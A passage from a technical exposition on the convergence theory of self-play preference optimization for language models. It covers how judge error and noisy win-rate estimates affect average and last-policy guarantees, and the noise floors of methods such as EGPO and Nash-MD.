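The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, so log |Π| replaces the number of responses. R limits how far training can move any log-probability in one round. C, the concentrability coefficient, measures how well the training pairs cover the responses of the exact and the learned policies. It is the fit's mean squared error on pairs drawn from those policies, divided by its mean squared error on the training pairs. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the exact update.

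If the training pairs come from the current policy, C depends strongly on the step size. The exact update increases any probability by at most a factor of e^η, so C is at most about e^(2η) when the learned policy is close to the exact one. This limit is 7.4 at η = 1 and nearly 500 million at η = 10. Tsai and colleagues point out that the bound is informative only when C is small, which is not guaranteed for a neural network.

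The theorem assumes that the training targets use exact win rates, so it covers the error from having few pairs but not errors in the win rates. Noisy win rates would bias the targets, because DNO's target for a pair is σ(w(y) − w(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the average of σ over noisy differences is not σ of the average difference. Suppose the true win rates are 0.75 and 0.25 and training estimates each from a single independent verdict. The average target is then 0.616 instead of 0.622, and the model learns a difference of 0.47 instead of 0.50, which is harmless. But Rosset and colleagues also propose scaling up the win rates to bring the targets close to one, and they use this to justify dropping the targets in the practical version. If training multiplied these noisy win rates by ten before applying σ, the learned difference would be only 0.11 after dividing by ten again.

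Rosset and colleagues expect the errors of successive rounds to add up in the average policy's guarantee, but they do not prove it. In the regret argument, an error of ξ in a response's log-probability has the same effect as an error of ξ/η in its win rate. The small steps that keep C low therefore require a more accurate fit.

### How judge error carries into the duality gap

Suppose the judge's probabilities P̂ differ from the true ones by at most ε for every pair of responses, and still add up to one when the two responses swap places. Self-play then approaches an equilibrium of the judge's game. If the average policy has a gap of g in that game, no opponent beats it more than 1/2 + g/2 of the time according to the judge. The true win rate of any opponent is at most ε higher, so

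true gap ≤ g + 2ε

K affects only g. As T grows, g vanishes and 2ε remains.

The worst case can occur with just two responses. Suppose that people prefer B to A slightly less than 55% of the time, and that the judge, wrong by 0.05, gives A a tiny advantage. Self-play then converges to always answering A. B beats this policy almost 55% of the time, so the true gap is almost 0.1. A judge error of 0.05 can therefore produce a gap as large as the one that remained after the 12,400 rounds in the table.

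The condition that the two probabilities add up to one rules out position bias, where a judge favours whichever response comes first. Without the condition, the same argument gives 4ε, because the current policy's estimated win rate against itself can also be wrong. Querying the judge on each pair in both orders and averaging the results restores the condition.

Some biases do not stop the average policy from converging to the right equilibrium. One example is the shrinkage from SPPO's self-comparisons. Apart from sampling error, the true regret is K/(K − 1) times the regret on the estimates, so the average regret per round still goes to zero. At K = 5, the regret bound is 1.25 times larger.

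### Why noise cancels the advantage of optimistic methods

Optimistic methods reach a gap of order 1/T, instead of 1/√T, by using the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. Optimistic multiplicative weights, for example, counts the most recent win rate twice in the running total. An inequality used by Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, shows why this works:

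regret ≤ log N/η + η Σ (change in payoffs)² − (1/(4η)) Σ (change in policy)²

The change in payoffs is the largest change in any response's win rate since the previous round, and the change in policy is the sum of the absolute changes in probability. When win rates are exact, they change only because the policy does, and the change in payoffs is never larger than the change in policy. For η up to 1/2, the last sum therefore cancels the middle one, and the regret stays below log N/η however long training lasts.

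With estimated win rates, two successive estimates differ even if the policy does not change. The middle sum then grows in proportion to T/K, and limiting it requires a step size of order √(K/T), which returns the rate to 1/√T. To preserve the faster rate, K would have to grow in proportion to T. Reaching a given gap would then take far fewer rounds than with one opponent per round, but the total number of opponents would be of the same order.

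Noise can also make an optimistic method fail outright. *No-Regret Learning in Games with Noisy Feedback* (Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which one player picks a number θ to minimize θφ and the other picks φ to maximize it. The equilibrium is at (0, 0). In each round, a coin toss decides whether the players see the gradient of 3θφ or of −θφ, so the feedback is right on average. The optimistic gradient method still moves away from the equilibrium, whether its steps are constant or shrinking, and the swings in its regret grow at least in proportion to the number of rounds T.

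Their remedy is to use different values for two step sizes that the method normally keeps equal. In each round, the player extrapolates from its current position using the previous gradient, plays the resulting point, and updates its position using the new gradient. If the extrapolation step is much larger than the update step, its stabilizing effect outweighs the noise. In the example, making it ten times larger stabilized the regret.

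How much this helps depends on the kind of noise. If the noise is multiplicative, shrinking in proportion to the gradient, Hsieh and colleagues prove that regret stays constant and play converges to an equilibrium. If it is additive, they prove regret of order √T, which is no better than without optimism. The noise in estimated win rates is additive. At the equilibrium of the 2/3 cycle, every response has a win rate of exactly one half, but a single verdict still has a variance of 1/4. Separate step sizes might therefore prevent a failure without restoring the 1/T rate.

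Even this is an extrapolation. Hsieh and colleagues prove their theorems for games where players can choose any real numbers, and they leave finite games with sampled feedback to future work. In the preference game, probabilities are bounded, so regret cannot exceed T/2 and the most extreme failures cannot occur.

### From an average of many models to a single one

The guarantee for noisy self-play covers the average policy, which is hard to deploy. Storing the policy from each of the 12,400 rounds of the K = 1 run would take about 170 terabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. Rosset and colleagues call the average policy unrealistic to deploy, and their practical algorithm instead returns whichever round's model does best on validation data. They justify this by proving that each exact update beats the policy before it, but this is a weaker property than approaching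 an equilibrium. In the worked round of the 2/3 cycle, the new policy beats the old one 50.1% of the time but has a larger duality gap.

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) extends the average-policy guarantee to models that offer users a choice of responses. If the model shows two responses and the user picks the better one, a policy that uses a random round's model for each prompt beats any single-response opponent with probability at least 2/3 minus the regret per round. Cai and Zheng too list having to maintain many models as a limitation.

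Cai, Luo and colleagues offer a way to make the last policy equal to the average one. An ordinary learning algorithm runs in the background and proposes policies π_1, π_2 and so on, but in round t the player uses their running average. The player then observes win rates w̄_t against the running average, while the background algorithm needs win rates against π_t. Because win rates are linear in the opponent's policy, subtraction recovers them:

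w_t = t w̄_t − (t − 1) w̄_{t−1}

With exact feedback and optimistic multiplicative weights in the background, the last policy's gap falls as log N/T.

Under noisy feedback, the subtraction multiplies the errors by t. At K = 5, an estimated win rate can have a standard deviation of 0.22, so by round 1,000 the recovered win rate would have an error of about 300, even though true win rates lie between 0 and 1. The version for bandit feedback limits this error by rapidly increasing the number of games per stage. In stage t, it holds the policy fixed for about N t⁴ games (ignoring a logarithmic factor) and plays uniformly at random in a fraction 1/t of them. Every response then gets at least about t³ trials, so the error in its estimated win rate is of order t^(−3/2), or t^(−1/2) after multiplying by t. Cai and colleagues show that only the squares of these errors matter, and that their sum grows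 slowly enough for the gap to fall roughly as 1/t.

Since t stages take on the order of t⁵ games, the gap falls as the inverse fifth root of the number of games. Reducing it tenfold takes about 100,000 times as many games, compared with 100 times as many for the ordinary average policy under bandit feedback. The fifth-root rate was still faster than the earlier rates cited for the last policy, which were inverse sixth or eighth roots.

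The reduction also does not solve the storage problem for language models, because the player has to use the running average in every round. A table of probabilities can store that average, but averaging the weights of two neural networks does not average their output probabilities. A developer could instead save the responses sampled in every round and train one model to imitate them all. This would approximate the average policy without storing any of the earlier networks, but the model's fitting error would add to the gap.

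## Theorems on the last policy without regularization: noise drives play to extremes

Averaging over many rounds cancels most sampling noise, but a developer who deploys the last policy doesn't benefit, because that policy results from every noisy update before it. If one response beats all the others and the steps are small enough, the last policy still converges to that response. If preferences are cyclic, noise drives the last policy away from the equilibrium and towards giving a single response almost every time.

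### How one noisy round changes the distance from equilibrium

Let π* be an equilibrium, and measure how far the current policy is from it by

H_t = KL(π* ‖ π_t) = Σ π*(y) log(π*(y)/π_t(y))

H grows without limit as π_t abandons a response that the equilibrium uses. Multiplicative weights adds ηŵ_t(y) − log Z_t to the log-probability of y, so one round changes H by

H_{t+1} − H_t = log Z_t − η ŵ_t(π*)

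Here ŵ_t(π*) is the average estimated win rate over responses drawn from π*, and Z_t is the normalizer. For small η, log Z_t is η times the mean of the estimates under π_t plus η²/2 times their variance. Unbiased estimates have a mean of 1/2 under π_t and of P(π* ≻ π_t) under π*, which gives

expected change in H ≈ −η (P(π* ≻ π_t) − 1/2) + (η²/2) E[Var_{π_t}(ŵ_t)]

The first term pulls the policy towards the equilibrium. It is never positive, because no policy beats π* more than half the time. The second term pushes the policy away from the equilibrium. In it, Var_{π_t}(ŵ_t) is the variance of the estimated win rates across responses drawn from the current policy.

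An exact version of the formula replaces the second term with the expected value of KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}), the distance the policy moves in the round. A KL divergence is never negative, so the second term points outwards at any step size. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and colleagues, 2023) starts its analysis from a decomposition of this kind.

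Part of the push has nothing to do with noise. The expected variance of the estimates is the variance of the true win rates plus a contribution from the errors, and the first part remains when K is infinite. It explains why the exact update in the 2/3 cycle moved the policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) further from equilibrium. That policy has H = 0.070, and one round at η = 1 raises H by these amounts on average, if all responses face the same opponents:

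| Win rates used in the update | Average rise in H |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.0006 |
| Five opponents, exact preference probabilities | 0.002 |
| One opponent, exact preference probabilities | 0.008 |
| Five opponents, one vote on each pair | 0.016 |
| One opponent, one vote on each pair | 0.08 |

With one opponent and one vote, noise accounts for more than 99% of the push toward extremes. Increasing the number of opponents, K, reduces only the noise contribution, which scales as 1/K. Reducing the step size, η, shrinks both contributions in proportion to η².

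### Rock-paper-scissors from the uniform policy

The pull is zero, leaving only the push, whenever the equilibrium π* gives every response positive probability. Each response must then win exactly half the time against π*, since otherwise some response would win more than half and π* would not be an equilibrium. Every policy therefore ties with π*, so P(π* ≻ π_t) − 1/2 = 0 for any current policy π_t.

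Rock-paper-scissors, a cycle in which each option always beats the next, shows this most clearly. The uniform policy is its equilibrium, and with exact win rates a model that starts there stays there. Suppose instead that the win rates are estimated from one sampled opponent, with η = 1, and that the opponent is rock. Paper then has an estimated win rate of 1, rock 1/2 and scissors 0. After the update, the policy plays paper with probability 0.51, rock with 0.31 and scissors with 0.19. H rises from 0 to 0.08, and the duality gap from 0 to 0.20. By symmetry, sampling paper or scissors would increase both by the same amounts. The formula gives half the variance of 1, 1/2 and 0, which is 0.083.

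In the second round, the opponent comes from the new policy. With probability 0.31 it is rock again, and H rises to 0.31. Otherwise the policy has the same three probabilities in a different order, so H stays at 0.08. The average H after two rounds is 0.15. H can also fall. If rock, paper and scissors are each the opponent once, every response has the same total and the policy is uniform again. But returns to uniform become rarer as the policy becomes lopsided, because it then draws its opponents unevenly.

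Sampling five opponents per round instead of one cuts the expected rise in the first round to a fifth, about 0.017. A large step size far outweighs this benefit. At η = 1,000, the value used in SPPO, one round with one sampled opponent would reduce the probability of rock to about e^−500 if training carried out the update in full.

### When one response beats all others

Suppose instead that response A beats every other response with probability at least 1/2 + m. The equilibrium is to always answer A, and H is −log π_t(A). The pull is at least ηm(1 − π_t(A)), because A has a margin of at least m against every response except itself.

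The push has a similar limit. The variance of a set of numbers is at most their mean squared distance from any fixed value. If that value is A's own estimate, only responses other than A contribute, each with a squared distance of at most 1, so the push is at most about (η²/2)(1 − π_t(A)). Both terms shrink at the same rate as the policy concentrates on A, so the pull stays larger than the push throughout if η is below roughly 2m. If A beats the others two times in three, a step size below 0.3 is small enough, even with one opponent and one vote per pair.

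This also proves convergence. In each round, H falls on average by at least a fixed multiple of 1 − π_t(A), and it cannot fall below zero. The expected sum of 1 − π_t(A) over all rounds is therefore finite, so π_t(A) approaches 1. The step size can stay constant because the estimates lie between 0 and 1.

Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos (2016), in *Exponentially fast convergence to (strict) equilibrium via hedging*, prove a version that allows unbounded errors and any number of players. They consider strict equilibria, in which each player has a unique best response. In the preference game, such an equilibrium is a response that beats every other more than half the time. Their learners see payoffs against sampled opponents, plus zero-mean noise of bounded variance, and shrink the step size so that the steps sum to infinity but their squares do not. If the equilibrium is strict in a global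 sense, as it is when one response beats all others, the last policy converges to it with probability 1, and the remaining distance falls exponentially in the sum of the step sizes. In their analysis, noise is the only reason to keep the steps small, because without it larger steps only speed up convergence.

Strictness is also necessary. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, prove that under noisy feedback an equilibrium is stable and attracts nearby play with high probability if and only if it is strict. Their feedback models include one sampled opponent per round. Mixed equilibria are unstable for any step sizes because a noisy round will sometimes give two responses in the mix different estimated win rates, and the update then changes the ratio of their probabilities by a definite amount. Play therefore cannot stay arbitrarily close to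 the equilibrium, though the argument leaves open whether it stays moderately close.

Most preference games over text probably fall between a full cycle and a clear winner. The equilibrium mixes a few good responses and gives the rest no probability. The pull then comes only from responses that lose to the equilibrium:

P(π* ≻ π_t) − 1/2 = Σ π_t(y) (1/2 − P(y ≻ π*))

Responses in the equilibrium's mixture contribute nothing to this sum. Training can therefore reliably eliminate bad responses, but the pull disappears as they do. The push keeps acting on the balance among the good responses.

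### Fixed step sizes over many rounds

The drift formula describes the average effect of one round. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, analyze play over an unlimited number of rounds. In each round, every player draws one option from its current mixed strategy, then scores all of its own options against the opponents' draws and applies multiplicative weights with a fixed step size. In the preference game, this corresponds to K = 1 with a judge that reports exact preference probabilities.

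Suppose the game has an equilibrium that uses every option, with probabilities that are ratios of whole numbers. Take any closed region of strategies in which every option has at least some fixed positive probability. Bailey and colleagues prove that once play has left such a region, the expected time until it returns is infinite. The fraction of rounds spent in the region also tends to zero with probability 1. At least one option therefore has a probability close to zero almost all of the time.

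For two players they prove a stronger result. If the step size is small enough and no row or column of the payoff table contains the same number twice, play spends almost all of its time near pure strategies, which choose a single option with certainty. This happens in rock-paper-scissors, for example, even though the equilibrium is to choose all three options with equal probability.

The proof begins with the same H, summed over the players. H is convex in the players' accumulated payoffs, so by Jensen's inequality its average after a random payoff is at least its value after the average payoff. The average payoff gives the exact update. Bailey and Piliouras had shown that the exact update raises H, so the noisy update also raises it on average.

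The proof also uses the fact that play can get from any reachable state to any other, just as one draw each of rock, paper and scissors restores the uniform policy. A general theorem about Markov chains, random processes whose next step depends only on the present state, then applies. If some quantity never decreases on average while the process is outside a region, and its jumps are bounded, the expected time to return to the region is infinite. The long-run share of time spent in a state is one divided by its expected return time, so this share is zero.

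The theorem concerns players who draw their options separately, while self-play trains one policy against its own samples. The first result still holds for self-play because the drift formula was derived for a single policy, H still has bounded jumps, and drawing opponents in the equilibrium's proportions still returns the policy to its starting point. Therefore, when a single policy learns rock-paper-scissors from sampled opponents at a fixed step size, the share of rounds it spends in any such region around the uniform policy tends to zero.

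Extreme play is compatible with the guarantee for the average policy. Bailey and colleagues simulated 90 random games with 10 to 40 options per player for 20,000 rounds each, and regret grew roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. They explain that regret grows mainly when the strategy changes, and that play spends long stretches near one pure strategy, where it hardly changes.

### Noise that never vanishes, in continuous time

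*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) reaches similar conclusions for a much wider class of games and noise. In its continuous-time model, each option's score grows at the rate of its current payoff, plus a random disturbance, and players convert the scores into probabilities. If the conversion is exponential, this is the limit of multiplicative weights as the step size goes to zero. The noise may depend on the players' strategies and be correlated across options, but the theorems mostly require that it never vanishes.

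Under this assumption, every player in every game comes within any chosen distance of a pure strategy, and the expected time to get there is finite. The bound on that time is too large to be useful for prediction. For the exponential conversion, the bound grows as e^λ/λ, where λ is proportional to ((N − 1)/ε)² for N options and a distance ε. With three options and ε = 0.1, the squared term is 400.

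Cauvin and colleagues also show that play can converge only to a pure Nash equilibrium. In games without one, such as rock-paper-scissors, learning under noise never converges. When play does converge, it reaches a reasonable strategy, but this result depends on how noise enters the model. In some models from biology and economics, strong noise can stabilize any pure strategy, including bad ones. But errors in estimated win rates enter through the log-probabilities, as in the model of Cauvin and colleagues. Engel and Piliouras (2023), in *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games*, analyse a different model and find that its long-run distributions consist entirely of pure strategies, however strong the noise is.

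For two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, Cauvin and colleagues prove that the expected value of H tends to infinity. Play leaves any region away from the boundary in finite expected time, and the expected time to return is infinite. The noise adds a drift of the same form as the formula above. If every option's payoff has independent noise of variance σ² per unit of time, the drift for each player is (σ²/2) Σ π(y)(1 − π(y)). This drift is largest for a uniform policy and falls to zero as the policy approaches a corner.

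An infinite average does not mean that every run converges to the boundary, as Cauvin and colleagues illustrate with a game in which all payoffs are zero. With two players and two options each, the players' log-odds follow a two-dimensional random walk, which keeps returning near its starting point, although the expected wait is infinite. With three players, the walk is three-dimensional and eventually leaves every bounded region for good. By the same reasoning, pure noise permanently drives a single policy to the boundary if it has four or more responses, because N responses have N − 1 independent log-ratios.

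Even near the boundary, play does not settle permanently on a subset of the options. Cauvin and colleagues show that in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, no proper subset of the options is stable and attracting. The policy typically puts nearly all its probability on one answer for a long time, then switches to another.

Two features of the model limit how directly it applies to sampled win rates. First, one unit of its time corresponds to 1/η rounds of training, so errors of variance s² per round give a noise level of σ² = ηs², which is at most η/(4K). The theorems hold for any positive noise level, but the effects take longer to appear when the steps are small or there are many opponents. Second, the model assumes that noise persists, but sampling noise can vanish. If a policy always gives the same response, it always draws the same opponent, so a judge that reports exact probabilities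 leaves no error. Noise remains in this case only if the judge casts random votes. The results of Bailey and colleagues don't require persistent noise, so the drift to extremes does not depend on that assumption.

### What shrinking the step size changes

The push is proportional to η², so shrinking the steps can limit its total. The lemma that bounded log Z in the average-policy proof also bounds the push in any round by η²/8. If the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the expected rise in H over all of training is therefore finite.

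When the equilibrium uses every response, H never falls on average, and its expected value now stays bounded. By the martingale convergence theorem, H therefore settles at a finite level, which is on average higher than where it started. If the steps still sum to infinity, the policy keeps circling the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance. Cauvin and colleagues conjecture the same pattern for their continuous-time model. Shrinking steps thus prevent the drift to extremes but do not bring the last policy to a mixed equilibrium.

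For rock-paper-scissors with one opponent per round and η_t = t^(−3/4), the squares of η_t sum to 2.6. Starting from the uniform policy, the expected value of H never exceeds about 0.22.

Steps that shrink more slowly may not be enough. In *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) study games with unbounded actions in which payoffs exert no net pull towards equilibrium. They prove that noise drives the expected distance from equilibrium to infinity at any constant step size, and note that the same happens with shrinking steps whose squares sum to infinity, such as 1/√t. As in continuous time, this holds on average, not necessarily in every run. The result does not transfer directly to probabilities, where the outward push fades near the boundary, but the dividing line is again whether the squared step sizes have a finite sum.

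The step size recommended for the average policy does not solve the problem either. It is fixed at √(8 log N/T), so a longer run has a smaller step but more rounds in which the push acts. These effects cancel, and the total push over T rounds is 4 log N times the average variance of the estimates, whatever T is. In rock-paper-scissors with one opponent per round, this total is at most about 0.73. A policy with probabilities 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 has about that value of H. The average policy's gap can therefore shrink to zero with longer training while the last policy gets no closer to the equilibrium.

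Lotidis and colleagues also note that developers tend to avoid shrinking steps because they are harder to tune and make progress very slow. With η_t = t^(−3/4), the first 10,000 rounds together move log-probabilities about as much as 37 rounds at η = 1. If there is a clear best response, the policy can still converge, since the pull has a fixed direction and convergence needs only an infinite sum of steps. In a cycle, the only benefit of the slower movement is that it keeps the policy contained.

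### What carries over to a few rounds of training

Language models train for only a few rounds of self-play, so theorems about infinitely many rounds do not predict what happens to them. The drift formula applies to a single round and shows when the drift could matter within a few rounds.

When a prompt has two equally good responses, each of which wins any comparison with probability 1/2, there is no cycle, and every mixture of the two is an equilibrium. If each win rate is estimated from five opponents with one vote per comparison, the difference between the two estimates has a variance of 0.1, and the log-odds between the responses follow a random walk. Starting from an even split, it takes about 87 rounds on average at η = 1 before one response has 95% of their combined probability, about 8,700 at η = 0.1, and only one or two at η = 10. Losing one response hardly matters if the two are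 different wordings of the same answer. But if they express two views on which people are evenly divided, the policy comes to favor one view only because of noise.

A neural network weakens the push towards extremes to the extent that it averages the errors of similar responses instead of memorizing them. But extremes are harder to escape in language models than in the theorems. Bailey and colleagues assume that every option receives a payoff estimate in every round, even options that a player almost never chooses. These estimates allow play to leave a corner. While a policy answers rock nearly every time, paper's log-probability gains η/2 on rock's in each round until paper takes over. Language-model training scores only the responses that the model generates. If paper's probability has fallen to one in a billion, no training batch will contain it, and its probability can recover only if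 the network happens to raise it along with similar responses. The theorems allow a policy to return from near-certainty after a long wait, but a language model trained without a pull towards a reference model may lose a response permanently.

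## Theorems on regularized games: convergence down to a noise floor

In an unregularized game with a mixed equilibrium, nothing stops noise from pushing the last policy towards extremes. KL regularization adds a pull that grows with the distance from equilibrium. With a fixed step size, the last policy approaches the equilibrium until the pull just offsets the noise, and then fluctuates. The noise floor is the distance from equilibrium at which the two balance.

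### Balancing the pull against the noise

From here on, π* is the equilibrium of the regularized game, and H_t = KL(π* ‖ π_t) is the current policy's distance from it. The exact regularized update leaves π* unchanged, which requires

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + P(y ≻ π*)/β + constant

Solving this for π_ref and substituting the result into the update with estimated win rates gives

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π*(y) + η(ŵ_t(y) − P(y ≻ π*)) + constant

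The first two terms average the current policy with the equilibrium on the scale of log-probabilities, and this shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − ηβ. The third term contains the true difference in win rates, P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π*), and the estimation error. The true difference has the same average over responses from π* as over responses from π_t, namely P(π* ≻ π_t) − 1/2. To first order in η, it therefore turns the policy around the equilibrium without changing the distance. The errors average to zero, but they push outwards through the same second-order effect as in the unregularized game. Near the equilibrium,

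expected H_{t+1} ≈ (1 − ηβ) H_t + η²s²/2

where s² is the variance of the estimated win rates due to sampling noise, averaged over responses drawn from the current policy. The true win rates add a push of their own, but near the equilibrium it is at most about η²H_t/4, which the pull outweighs if η is well below 4β. Pull and noise balance at

H = ηs²/(2β)

This is a heuristic, and a slightly pessimistic one. It leaves out part of the pull, which near the equilibrium roughly doubles the contraction and halves the floor. With five opponents and one vote per pair, s² is at most 0.05, which gives these values:

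| β | η | Rounds to cut the distance tenfold, without noise | Heuristic floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 22 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 230 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2,300 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 23,000 | 0.025 |

A floor of 0.025 is the distance from an even split between two responses to a 61:39 split. No fixed step size removes the floor while noise persists, because even a policy that starts at the equilibrium moves about η²s²/2 away from it in one noisy round.

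### What the EGPO theorem guarantees

Zhou and colleagues prove a floor of this kind for Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO), which takes two half-steps per round. Leaving out the normalizing constants, they are

log π_{t+1/2}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η · (estimated win rate of y against π_t)

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η · (estimated win rate of y against π_{t+1/2})

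The first half-step is an ordinary regularized round, but EGPO uses its result only as a forecast of the next opponent. The second half-step starts again from π_t and updates it with win rates against that forecast. This counteracts cycling because the update is based on the predicted next opponent instead of the previous one.

For each half-step, the theorem makes the noise assumptions described earlier: unbiased, independent, sub-Gaussian errors with variance parameter σ². For N possible responses and a step size η of at most 1/(β + 2N + 1), it states that

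expected KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T · KL(π* ‖ π_0) + 4σ² log(3N)/β

Zhou and colleagues describe EGPO as robust to noise because noise adds a constant without changing the rate of convergence, but that constant can be very large. With 100 responses, β = 0.1 and five opponents with one vote each, σ² is 0.05 and the floor is 4 × 0.05 × log 300 / 0.1 = 11.4 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). No policy over 100 responses is more than log 100 = 4.6 nats from the uniform one, so a model that starts from the uniform policy is already closer to the equilibrium than the theorem guarantees after any amount of training.

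Lowering the floor to 0.1 nats takes about 570 opponents in each half-step. The step size can be at most 0.005, so each round removes 0.05% of the remaining distance. At that rate, shrinking the first term from 4.6 to 0.1 takes about 7,700 rounds. Scoring 100 responses against 570 opponents twice per round takes almost 900 million verdicts in total.

### Why the published floor is too high

At the same step size, the balance argument gives a floor of 0.0012 nats, about 9,000 times lower. Most of this discrepancy comes from one inequality in the proof. The noise enters as η times a product of two differences, one between the errors of the two half-steps and one between the policies π_{t+1} and π_{t+1/2}. Zhou and colleagues bound the product by half the sum of the squares, which leaves a noise term proportional to η. The pull is also proportional to η, so the step size cancels out of the floor.

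But the two policies differ only by the effect of a step of size η, so their difference is small too. Giving the two squares different weights turns the noise term into 8η²σ² log(3N), and the floor becomes

8ησ² log(3N)/β

This is the published floor multiplied by 2η. In the example, still with five opponents, it is 0.11 nats instead of 11.4. The remaining factor of about 90 arises mainly because the proof uses the largest error among all responses, while the push depends on the average squared error under the current policy.

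The step-size limit is also stricter than necessary. It contains N because the proof allows a change in the opponent's policy to affect win rates by up to N times its size. Preference probabilities never exceed 1, so a factor of 1 is enough, and the limit becomes 1/(β + 3). In the example, this allows steps of 0.32, which cut the distance tenfold in 70 rounds instead of 4,600 but raise the improved floor to 7.4 nats.

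Zhou and colleagues list EGPO's noise effect as order σ²/(ηβ²) in their comparison of algorithms. This applies to the reverse divergence, KL(π_T ‖ π*), for which the example gives a floor of 46,000 nats. Contrary to the balance argument, that floor would rise further with smaller steps, because the proof isolates this divergence by dividing by ηβ. So there is a noise floor at any fixed step size, but EGPO's formulas are little help in estimating its size.

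When responses share opponents, their errors violate the independence assumption, but the conclusion still holds because the lemma that bounds the largest error adds up the contributions of the N responses, which works for correlated errors too. The mean-zero assumption is harder to drop, so training must draw fresh opponents for the second half-step, and the theorem doesn't cover estimates that SPPO's self-comparison shrinks towards one half.

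### A much lower floor for Nash-MD

Zhou and colleagues list no noise result for any method except EGPO and consider it unclear whether the others allow one. For Nash-MD, a short argument provides it. Nash-MD first forms the mixture

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ)

It then draws opponents from m_t and applies multiplicative weights to m_t itself. Suppose the estimated win rates are unbiased and lie between 0 and 1. With Z_t as the normalizer, the new distance is

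H_{t+1} = KL(π* ‖ m_t) − η ŵ_t(π*) + log Z_t

Hoeffding's lemma gives log Z_t ≤ η ŵ_t(m_t) + η²/8, as in the proof for the average policy, and ŵ_t(m_t) averages 1/2 because the opponents come from m_t. The definition of the mixture implies

KL(π* ‖ m_t) ≤ (1 − ηβ) H_t + ηβ (KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(m_t ‖ π_ref))

Finally, π* is the equilibrium, so its regularized payoff against m_t is at least 1/2:

P(π* ≻ m_t) − 1/2 ≥ β (KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(m_t ‖ π_ref))

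On average, the advantage of π* over m_t therefore cancels the second term in the bound on KL(π* ‖ m_t), leaving

expected H_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ηβ) H_t + η²/8

The floor is at most η/(8β) for any number of responses, even with one opponent and one vote per pair. At β = 0.1 and the step size that EGPO's theorem allows in the example, this bound is 0.006 nats.

The same bound applies when the win rates are exact. The guarantee that Zhou and colleagues list for Nash-MD with a fixed step size also contains a term of order η/β, even without noise. Part of this error is real, because opponents drawn from the mixture differ slightly from the current policy and shift the point where training settles.

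Shrinking the step size over time removes the noise floor. With η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)), the inequality bounds the expected distance by 1/(2β²(T + 1)), which has the same form as the 8/(β²(T + 1)) bound that Munos and colleagues prove for exact win rates. At β = 0.1, the expected distance falls to 0.1 nats within 500 rounds. With 100 responses and one opponent per round, this takes 50,000 verdicts, compared with almost 900 million under EGPO's theorem. Both counts assume that every response is scored in every round.

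### INPO and MPO with exact updates

INPO's guarantee for the last policy is of order 1/T. It assumes that every policy produced during training stays close to the reference, and Zhou and colleagues object that this assumption is neither verified nor easy to ensure. The theorem doesn't cover how errors in the fit would accumulate.

MPO has a faster convergence rate. Wang and colleagues apply a general theorem on regularized games, which shows that the distance is multiplied by 1/(1 + ηβ) each round if η is at most β/L². L measures how strongly a change in the opponent's policy can affect win rates, and is at most 1 in the preference game. MPO's basic update is the regularized multiplicative-weights update with η/(1 + ηβ) in place of η, so the balance argument predicts a noise floor for MPO too, although the theorem assumes exact win rates.

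### Smaller steps and a different kind of pull

In an unregularized game, a shrinking step size contains the drift only if the squares of the steps have a finite sum. In a regularized game, the step size can shrink much more slowly, because regularization keeps erasing the effect of old errors. The noise floor falls in proportion to the current step size, and the policy's error can fall with it as long as the steps sum to infinity.

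Abe and colleagues prove convergence of this kind for an algorithm that uses mutation instead of a KL penalty. Their mutation-driven multiplicative weights (M2WU) adds a correction to each estimated win rate:

μ (r(y) − π_t(y)) / π_t(y)

Here r is a reference policy that gives every response nonzero probability, and μ is the mutation rate. In the limit of small steps, the correction moves probability from the current policy to the reference at rate μ. A response whose probability is close to zero gets a very large bonus, whereas under a KL penalty the bonus grows only with the logarithm of 1/π_t(y).

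With exact win rates and a small enough fixed step size, M2WU converges exponentially fast to a policy whose duality gap in the original game is at most 2μ. With noisy win rates, it converges to the same policy with probability 1 if the step size shrinks as t^(−λ). If the errors are bounded, any λ with 0 < λ ≤ 1 works, so the step size can shrink very slowly. The theorem for noisy win rates gives no convergence rate, and it assumes that no response's probability ever falls below some fixed positive level.

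That last assumption is about the course of training, which a developer cannot directly choose. Suppose there are three responses, the reference is uniform, and η and μ are both 0.1. If noise lowers a response's probability to 0.001, the correction multiplies it by about 28, a reasonable recovery. If the probability falls to 0.0001, the correction multiplies the response's weight by about e^33, giving it nearly all of the policy's probability.

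### Online IPO: growing batches and a second anchor

The theorems so far treat the policy as a table with a separate entry for each response. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studies policies with shared parameters, which are closer to a neural network. It shows that online IPO matches a self-play policy gradient on every sampled pair, not just on average, up to scaling and clipping. The paper's guarantee holds with high probability instead of on average, which is more useful to a developer who trains a model only once.

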